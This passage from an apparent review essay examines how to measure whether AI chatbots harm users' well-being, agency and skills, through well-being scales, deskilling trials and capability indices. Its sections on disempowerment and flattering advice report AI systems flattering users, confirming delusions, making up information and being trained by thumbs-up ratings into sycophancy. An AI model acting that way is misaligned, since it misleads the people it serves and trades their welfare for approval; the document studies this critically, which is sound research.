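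A strict limit on change would also rule out some legitimate influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences come from something like addiction. A gambler who asks an app to help him stop wanting to bet wants it to change him as much and as quickly as possible. His request doesn't guarantee that the app's methods are fair, but it gives the app permission to try. Ana asked her chatbot for company, but she never gave it permission to make her care less about her friends.

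## Do users' choices and ratings show how they fare?

A chatbot that has led Ana to care less about her friends may also have led her to rate it highly. To find out whether users' approval matches how they fare, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what users think of the product, and one candidate is subjective well-being.

### Asking people how their lives are going

Researchers sometimes ask people to judge their lives as a whole. On the Cantril ladder, people place themselves on a step from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, they rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal, from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 5 and 35. Researchers also ask about feelings, for example by messaging people at random moments to find out how happy or anxious they are. Loneliness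 scales measure how often someone feels left out or short of company.

The main advantage of these questions is that they are not about the product. A user can like every answer a chatbot gives her and still report that she is lonelier than last year. Researchers can also put the same questions to people who have never used a chatbot, to estimate what users' lives would be like without one. The user judges her own life, so nobody has to draw up a list of capabilities for her or decide which of her conflicting preferences counts. She also doesn't need to know what is making her life worse. If late nights with the chatbot make Ben tired and irritable, his answers can reflect that even if he blames his job.

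How people feel can differ from how they judge their lives. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI assistants should serve users' long-term well-being, gives the example of an athlete who feels intense discomfort in the gym but pride at a personal record. An AI companion could likewise cheer people up every evening without making them any more satisfied with their lives.

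Adaptation is a problem for these scales too. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to improvements, so short-term gains in well-being may not last, and people also get used to losses. Suppose Ana put herself on step 7 before her friendships lapsed and puts herself there again now. She may really be as happy with less. But the best life she can imagine may also be worse than it used to be, so step 7 now stands for a worse life than before. A randomised trial doesn't solve this if the chatbot changes how people use the scale.

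An average also treats every one-point change as equally important. If half of an app's users moved from 6 to 8 and the other half from 6 to 4, the average would stay at 6, though many people would say the losses mattered more. Someone may also be content only because she believes something false. A fall in reported well-being is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a steady score is much weaker evidence that all is well.

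### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

The largest study of approval and possible harm didn't measure well-being at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, and they count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone really values, they graded each conversation for its potential to have these effects:

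- Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could give the user false beliefs, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when she hands over decisions or actions that express her values, for example by sending her partner a message that the assistant wrote.

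A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
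| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life |

Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. About 40% of the sample concerned software development, so an average across all conversations is a poor measure of the potential in conversations about companionship.

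Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Going by the rates in the table, that is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. The true shares may be higher, because people who regret following advice often don't return to the same conversation to say so.

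To compare these patterns with users' approval, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to her values. But it was still above average when users had apparently taken on false beliefs.

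The fall in approval is less informative than it looks, because the signs of distorted actions and judgements often included expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret taking advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because if a chatbot has convinced a man that his family is plotting against him, he has no reason to give it a low rating.

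Flagged conversations may get higher approval because users like having their views confirmed. Someone in a crisis may also be grateful for a reply that was useful in other ways, or may give a rating more readily than someone fixing a spreadsheet. A difference in topics doesn't explain the pattern, which held within each subject area. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings also apply to whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them.

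A flagged conversation may not have harmed anyone. If a woman asks whether her partner is manipulative and Claude says yes, the classifier can flag the reply for judging him on her account alone. But he may well be manipulative, and she may be much better off if she leaves him. This is why Sharma and colleagues describe their measure as one of potential.

They checked the classifier mainly by comparing its grades with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that called everything mild would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. When severe cases make up less than 0.1% of conversations, a few errors could also change the rate considerably. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and an Anthropic model did the grading. The company published an unflattering result, but outsiders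 can't repeat the analysis on its users' conversations, though they can use the published prompts to study other assistants.

The definition also separates disempowerment from welfare. Sharma and colleagues consider someone who values deep friendships, sees her situation accurately and puts effort into relationships, but lives too far from other people to maintain friendships. She isn't disempowered in their sense, though she may be very lonely. Their study is therefore better evidence of whether users think and act according to their own judgment and values than of how well their lives go.

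### Flattering advice

Experiments can supply the comparison that the thumbs data lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

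Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI system. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. Cheng and colleagues had already reported the first and third experiments in an October 2025 version of the paper.

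The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
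| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, and some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. When they wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A warmer tone didn't change participants' judgements of the conflict. Telling them the reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

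These results show more clearly than the thumbs data that ratings can reward flattery, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it or not. It is less clear that the flattery harmed them. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much the sycophantic model hardened people's views and how much the critical one softened them. Compared with no advice, the sycophantic model's effect could be much smaller than the table suggests.

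The study also had no outside judgment of who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers asked for ambiguous and fairly minor ones, so some participants probably had nothing to apologise for. An unrepaired quarrel can end a friendship, but the study measured what participants intended just after one conversation, not whether they later lost anyone. The effect on willingness to repair was also much smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones.

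OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become conspicuously flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

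According to OpenAI's account, some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and a small-scale trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The account comes from the company that made the mistake and contains no figures on how users fared, but it documents a case in which ratings contributed first to a worse product and then to its approval.

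Users' complaints also exposed the problem, however. Within days, people were posting screenshots of the model's absurd praise. These complaints, made after looking at the model's behaviour, were more reliable than the buttons users had pressed during conversations. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained again when a later assistant seemed cold, so giving fewer compliments doesn't automatically make an assistant better.

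Training on human preferences doesn't always push this hard towards flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had also trained to favour honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Users who pressed thumbs-up seemed to prefer disempowering replies, but the preference model selected neither for nor against such replies.

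### Loneliness and time spent with chatbots

None of this evidence shows whether users' lives get better or worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

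The first version of the paper reported some differences between the assigned groups, but the revised version of October 2025 reported no significant effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot did fare worse, but they chose how long to spend. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. Because everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

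The absence of significant effects doesn't show that the design of a chatbot makes no difference. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people, so an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group. Fang and colleagues had about 330 for each of text and the two voices, enough to detect an effect of about 0.22. Taking account of people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, but probably not by enough to find every effect that would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

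Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, immediately afterwards and over a week. Talking to the companion relieved it more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students without one.

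In another experiment, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. So a companion can look good or bad depending on what it replaces. If the housebound man would otherwise watch videos alone, these results suggest that his companion is good for him, at least in the short term. Ana would otherwise have seen her friends, so for her the relevant comparison is with other people.

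Longer trials are less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues describe two randomised studies of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In the second, published in 2025, people readily acted on an AI system's advice about their lives but were no better off for it. People who take advice usually think it is good, so this result shows a gap between behaviour and welfare. Neither finding shows that the AI systems harmed their users.

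The study closest to Ana's case is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and also used it more for company and told it more about themselves. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

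The estimated effects are small. One standard deviation more interaction with chatbots was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation less time with people was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with people. After controlling for time with people, the researchers found no significant link between chatbot use and well-being.

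We would expect this if companions harm people mainly by taking the place of friends. We would also expect it if people turned to chatbots after their friends moved away. Zhang and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they measured chatbot use and company at the same time, in the second survey. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't take part again, and they may have fared differently. The outcome measure, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, covers people's social lives as well as their mood, so someone like Ana, who is content but rarely sees anyone, could score lower on it than on a plain question about happiness. That makes it better at detecting her loss, but more dependent on a view about what a good life contains.

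### What Facebook users gained by leaving

An older experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), directly compared a willingness-to-accept figure with reported well-being. The researchers asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median was about $100. They then paid a randomly chosen group of those who asked for less than about $100 to deactivate.

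People who deactivated their accounts gained about an hour a day, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They had given up something valuable by the consumption measure, but they later reported being slightly better off without it.

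Product market traps can't easily explain this, because someone who leaves a trap while others stay should feel worse. The participants' friends mostly stayed on Facebook, but the participants felt slightly better anyway. More likely, some of them misjudged what leaving would be like. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to stay off it, as we would expect if they had learned something.

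The participants still placed some value on Facebook, though, and they may have been right to. A woman who gets news of distant cousins through Facebook may want to keep it even if it makes her no happier, just as parents may want children without expecting to be more cheerful. Well-being scales give little weight to what she knows about her family or politics. The experiment also left out the people who asked for the most money, who may have been right about what they would lose. It therefore shows that the price people put on a product can overstate what it does for their mood, but not whether mood or money is the better measure of their welfare.

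No comparable result exists for companion chatbots, and the Facebook figure may not carry over, because a chatbot doesn't show its users other people's holidays and can't pass on invitations. But the same design could be used with Ana and Ben. After recording their $150 valuations, researchers could take away the chatbot for a month and see how they felt. Ben would probably soon be seeing his friends again. Ana might feel worse, because her friends have stopped asking her out. If so, the trial would suggest that the chatbot was good for her, and it would miss her loss for the same reason her $150 valuation did.

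### Asking users later

If users' immediate approval is a poor guide to how they fare, developers could ask for it later. Anderson and colleagues propose that every large provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. The provider would judge the mode by outcomes days or weeks after the conversation, such as less regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it.

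Asking users for ratings later would help in the cases that Cheng and colleagues studied. Someone who is told that her sister was entirely to blame for an argument may like the reply at first but regret following it a month later, when the two still aren't speaking. In an invented example, 80% of users give a flattering assistant an immediate thumbs-up, compared with 70% for a frank one. A month later, 50% of the flattering assistant's users say they would take the same advice again, compared with 65% of the frank one's. A company would keep the flattering assistant if it used the immediate ratings but drop it if it used the later answers.

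Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are difficult to train on, because a developer can't easily tell which of a hundred replies caused a regret that a user reports later. Training then tends to rely on more plentiful signals, such as immediate ratings. A company could avoid part of this difficulty by using users' later reports to choose between whole versions of its assistant. It could randomly assign users to two versions and compare how the groups fared, without tracing each regret to a particular reply.

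Many users wouldn't answer the follow-up. Suppose 40% reply, and 65% of those are glad they took the advice. The true share among all users could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the nonrespondents are glad, to 86%, if all of them are. People who quit the product in disgust, or whose lives have gotten much worse, may be the least likely to respond, so a company would have to work to reach a small random sample instead of emailing everyone.

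Even a complete set of answers would miss people who don't know that anything went wrong. The users who adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude still approved of those conversations, and a month's delay might only have made the beliefs firmer. Regret is also an unreliable sign of bad advice, since good advice can turn out badly. A man who took a sensible job at a company that then went bankrupt may regret the decision, even though the assistant that helped him think it through did nothing wrong.

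Training on delayed approval could also reward a system for changing its users' wishes. It scores the system by what users want at the end, which is one of the standards that Carroll, Foote and their co-authors found inadequate. An assistant could reduce regret by helping people make better decisions, or by persuading them that their decisions had been good. A longer delay gives it more conversations in which to persuade them. Outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the assistant, such as whether she finished her course or still speaks to her sister, are harder to influence in this way, provided she chose the goals before the conversations began.

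An optional mode largely avoids paternalism, because a user who asks for a coach has agreed to hear things she won't like. Her request is like Ben's at noon for the chatbot to close at eleven. But people who enjoy flattery may never switch the mode on, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. Ana would also have had little reason to ask for a coach, since she wasn't trying to solve a problem. If a company asked her today whether she regretted using the chatbot, she would say no.

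## Can losses of capability be measured?

Ana would say that she regrets nothing, so finding out what she has lost by using the chatbot requires finding out what she could do if she tried. The standard objection to the capability approach is that nobody can observe what a person could do. Ana and Ben each saw friends once last month, but Ben could have seen them more often, and a diary of that month would not show this. Researchers have tried to address the problem by asking people what they are able to do, counting the basic things they lack, taking an AI system away and testing its users, and testing the system itself.

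### Asking people what they are able to do

In 2012 the health economists Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast published ICECAP-A, a short questionnaire for adults. It covers five attributes: stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement (including making progress) and enjoyment. For each attribute, people choose one of four statements, which for attachment range from being able to have a lot of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any. The statements describe what people can have, so someone who is alone by choice can still choose the highest level.

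Each level of each attribute has a value, and the score is the sum of the five values:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j(l_j),$$

where $l_j$ is the level a person chooses on attribute $j$ and $v_j$ gives its value. Full capability on every attribute scores 1, and no capability on any scores 0. The values come from a survey of the British public, in which people looked at sets of five statements, one for each attribute, and picked the best and the worst thing about living that way. As an invented example, suppose that the four levels of attachment are worth 0.23, 0.19, 0.10 and 0. If Ana fell from the top level to the third and nothing else changed, her score would drop from 1 to 0.87, while Ben's would stay at 1.

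The economist Paul Anand and his co-authors gave British adults a much longer survey, with dozens of questions based on Nussbaum's list. They found that answers about many areas of life were linked to how satisfied people were overall, which is some evidence that the questions cover things that matter to people. But cheerful people may also answer every question more positively, including questions about their options.

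Both questionnaires rely on people knowing what they could do. Ana hasn't rung anyone for months, so she may wrongly assume that her friends would come if she did, and choose the top statement. She may also have come to think of one evening a month as a lot of time with friends. The user who wrongly believes that her friends are tired of her would make the opposite mistake and report losing an option she still has. More concrete questions should reduce these errors. A researcher could ask Ana how many people would probably come if she invited them for next Saturday, and when she last invited anyone. Nobody seems to have used either questionnaire to study chatbot users, although adding five questions to a trial like the one with ChatGPT would take little extra work.

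### Counting deprivations

A regulator may mainly want to know how many users have fallen below a decent minimum. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method for counting people who fall short in several ways at once, which the United Nations Development Programme uses for its global index of poverty. The method requires a cut-off for each dimension, below which a person is deprived in that dimension. It also requires an overall cut-off, $k$, which is the share of dimensions in which a person must be deprived to be counted.

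Suppose an evaluator studies five chatbot users and gives four dimensions equal weight. A user is deprived in:

- company, if she couldn't see a friend or relative within a week if she wanted to;
- sleep, if she can't get seven hours on most nights;
- skill, if she can't do a basic task from her job or course without AI;
- control, if she can't go a day without the chatbot when she has decided to.

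| User | Company | Sleep | Skill | Control | Share deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Deprived | – | – | – | 1/4 |
| Ben | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Third user | Deprived | Deprived | – | – | 2/4 |
| Fourth user | Deprived | Deprived | Deprived | – | 3/4 |
| Fifth user | – | – | – | Deprived | 1/4 |

Let $n$ be the number of users, $q$ the number whose share of deprivations $c_i$ is at least $k$, $H$ the proportion of users counted, and $A$ the average share of deprivations among those counted. The overall measure is

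$$M_0 = H \times A, \qquad H = \frac{q}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i:\, c_i \ge k} c_i.$$

With $k$ at one half, only the third and fourth users count. $H$ is 2/5, $A$ is the average of 2/4 and 3/4, or 0.625, and $M_0$ is 0.25. If the third user also lost the ability to do her job without AI, $M_0$ would rise to 0.30, but the headcount $H$ would stay the same because it already includes her.

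Ana isn't in the count. If $k$ were 1/4, the count would include her and the fifth user, and $M_0$ would be 0.35. Even then, Ana would drop out if the cut-off for company were one evening a month. Whoever uses the method has to make these choices, though the method makes them visible. Like other measures based on thresholds, it also misses losses that leave people above the minimum.

The figure of 0.25 describes how users are living, and some of them may have been just as deprived before they opened the chatbot. To measure harm, the evaluator needs the same figure for similar people without access to the chatbot. If $M_0$ were 0.15 in a randomly chosen group still waiting for access, the chatbot would have added 0.10. The evaluator also needs data to fill in the table. The global poverty index mostly records what households have or have done, such as years of schooling, because this is easier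 to check than what they could have done.

### Taking the system away

Skills are easier to test than friendships, because a researcher can take away the AI system and test what people can do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with GPT Base, which was much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes.

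GPT Base raised scores during practice by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When everyone then took a test without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. With GPT Tutor, this loss largely disappeared. The pupils who used GPT Base could still do everything they could do before the term began, but they had learned less than they would have from their books, so they were worse off than under the baseline.

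Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar result among working programmers. They gave 52 regular Python users up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who'd had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (the paper gives the difference as 17%), and they hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The biggest gap was in finding errors in code, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

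Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so more motivated participants may have both asked better questions and learned more.

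*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through twelve fraction problems, and then everyone did three more without it. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But these figures exclude people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the experiment was repeated with a test of skill beforehand, the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers, but they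 too had chosen how to use the AI, so the gap may not be due to how they used it.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget fractions. They may have been less practised by the end, or annoyed when the help vanished without warning. The researchers paid a fixed sum and told participants there was no penalty for wrong answers, so someone who skipped a problem may have been able to solve it. A test without AI still records only what people do, which doesn't show what they can do unless they have a good reason to try. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lost persistence, which is worth knowing about but is different from losing the ability to do fractions.

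Taking the system away is also difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

### Skills people already had

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before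 and after its introduction. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Their trial followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

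| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas after the AI system arrived even when they were using it, although this smaller drop wasn't statistically significant. If the doctors had only lost unaided skill, we would expect examinations with AI to find at least as many adenomas as those before it, so something else may have changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account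 for part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, 0.69, is outside that range. However, the Norwegian study could have missed a decline in how often doctors spotted growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, that matched more than 4,700 examinations at one centre over three years. That study also found no decline without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study team included developers of the AI system.

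The evidence that AI slows the learning of a new skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erodes an old one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) is similarly cautious about the harm from relying on AI, because the evidence for it comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. The review doesn't list the Norwegian trial among the studies it appraised. AI doesn't always slow learning, as GPT Tutor shows. The literature review in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites several studies in which AI improved learning.

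### If the tool stays available

Losing a skill may not matter if people never have to do without the tool. By the definition in Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment, a driver who can't find her way without a navigation app isn't disempowered, because she still decides where to go and gets there. In London and Heidari's model, her ability to reach the hospital used to depend on her own characteristics, $c$, and now depends on her resources, $x$. As long as the app works, the set of things she can do and be is as large as before.

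The driver's loss matters on days when the app doesn't work, but it is trivial if that happens on one trip in a thousand and she can ask a passer-by for directions. The Polish doctors had to work without AI on some dates by design, so any decline in their own skill would have mattered immediately. Their patients were most at risk, although the doctors were the users. It also matters who controls the tool, because a company can charge a driver more for its app if she depends on it than if she could do without it.

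People need some skills to use a tool well. A programmer has to notice when an AI assistant's code is wrong, and the ability to find errors suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Keeping the assistant available doesn't restore that ability, because the programmer needs it to check the assistant's work. A driver needs much less skill to supervise a navigation app, because she can usually tell when it has taken her to the wrong place.

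Aouad and colleagues show how people could be worse off even with permanent access to AI. In their model, what a person puts into a task combines her skill, her effort and the AI's help, and she stops adding effort when more isn't worth the trouble. Suppose the three add up, she stops at a total of 10, and her skill supplies 4. Without AI, she adds 6 of effort. If an assistant supplies 3, she adds only 3 and the total is still 10. But if skill grows through effort, she now learns less. They prove that in the long run more assistance can make people less productive on average, depending on how strongly it reduces learning and how much it adds to output. The result is theoretical, and a study of a few months would probably be too short to detect the effect.

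Permanent access to a companion chatbot doesn't help Ana in the way that permanent access to a navigation app helps the driver. The app gets the driver to the hospital she used to find by herself, whereas the chatbot gives Ana company but can't bring back the friends she used to see.

### Testing the system instead of the user

Testing people is slow, so some researchers test how AI systems behave instead. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured six behaviours that they expect to support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting willingly in her environment. The six behaviours are asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

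For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked the replies of 25 AI models, starting at 10 points and deducting for faults. In the learning test, a student asks for guidance without the answer, and an assistant loses 7 points for giving the answer anyway. The test of whether assistants respect unusual values uses imaginary users who care a great deal about things like palindromes and have to choose between these and something conventional like money.

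Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not manipulating values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on respecting unusual values. Its Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%, so newer models aren't necessarily better at supporting agency. The model that marked the responses agreed fairly well with the average of several human raters, and better than individual raters agreed with each other.

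The benchmark can be run quickly on a new model, and every model gets the same messages. But each test covers a single reply to an invented user, and nobody has shown that people whose assistants score well keep more of their abilities. A companion app would lose points for agreeing to be someone's companion, whether the user was Ana or the housebound man with nobody else to talk to. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would consider such a role appropriate. They also warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. An assistant trained to ask a question before every answer would score better on clarifying questions but could be exhausting to use.

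Other researchers have tried to define a person's options mathematically. Sturgeon and colleagues mention empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions $A$ determine the future state of her world $S'$:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. In the earlier table of four ways of living, the chatbot took Ben from two options to four and left Ana with two, so Ben's empowerment rose from one bit to two and Ana's stayed at one. The measure does not reflect Ana's loss because it counts options regardless of their value.

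A measure of power deals with this by asking how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals, and averaging:

$$\text{power} = \sum_g P(g)\, \max_{b \in Q} v_g(b),$$

where $P(g)$ is the weight of goal $g$ and $v_g(b)$ is how well the way of living $b$ serves it. Using the earlier scores, the best Ana could do without the chatbot was 0.8 for friendship and 0.4 for relaxation. Now it is 0.3 and 0.7. Ben can have 0.8 for friendship or 0.7 for relaxation. If both goals have equal weight, power without the chatbot was 0.6, and it is now 0.5 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. So this measure does tell them apart, although the result for Ana again depends on how much weight friendship gets.

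Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed a more realistic version as a goal for AI systems to pursue. They estimate how likely people with limited foresight are to reach each of a wide variety of possible goals, given how others behave. They then combine the results so that a gain for someone with little power counts for more. The calculation requires a model of the person's world. For Ana, this would have to include whether each of her friends would still answer the phone, which an evaluator doesn't know.

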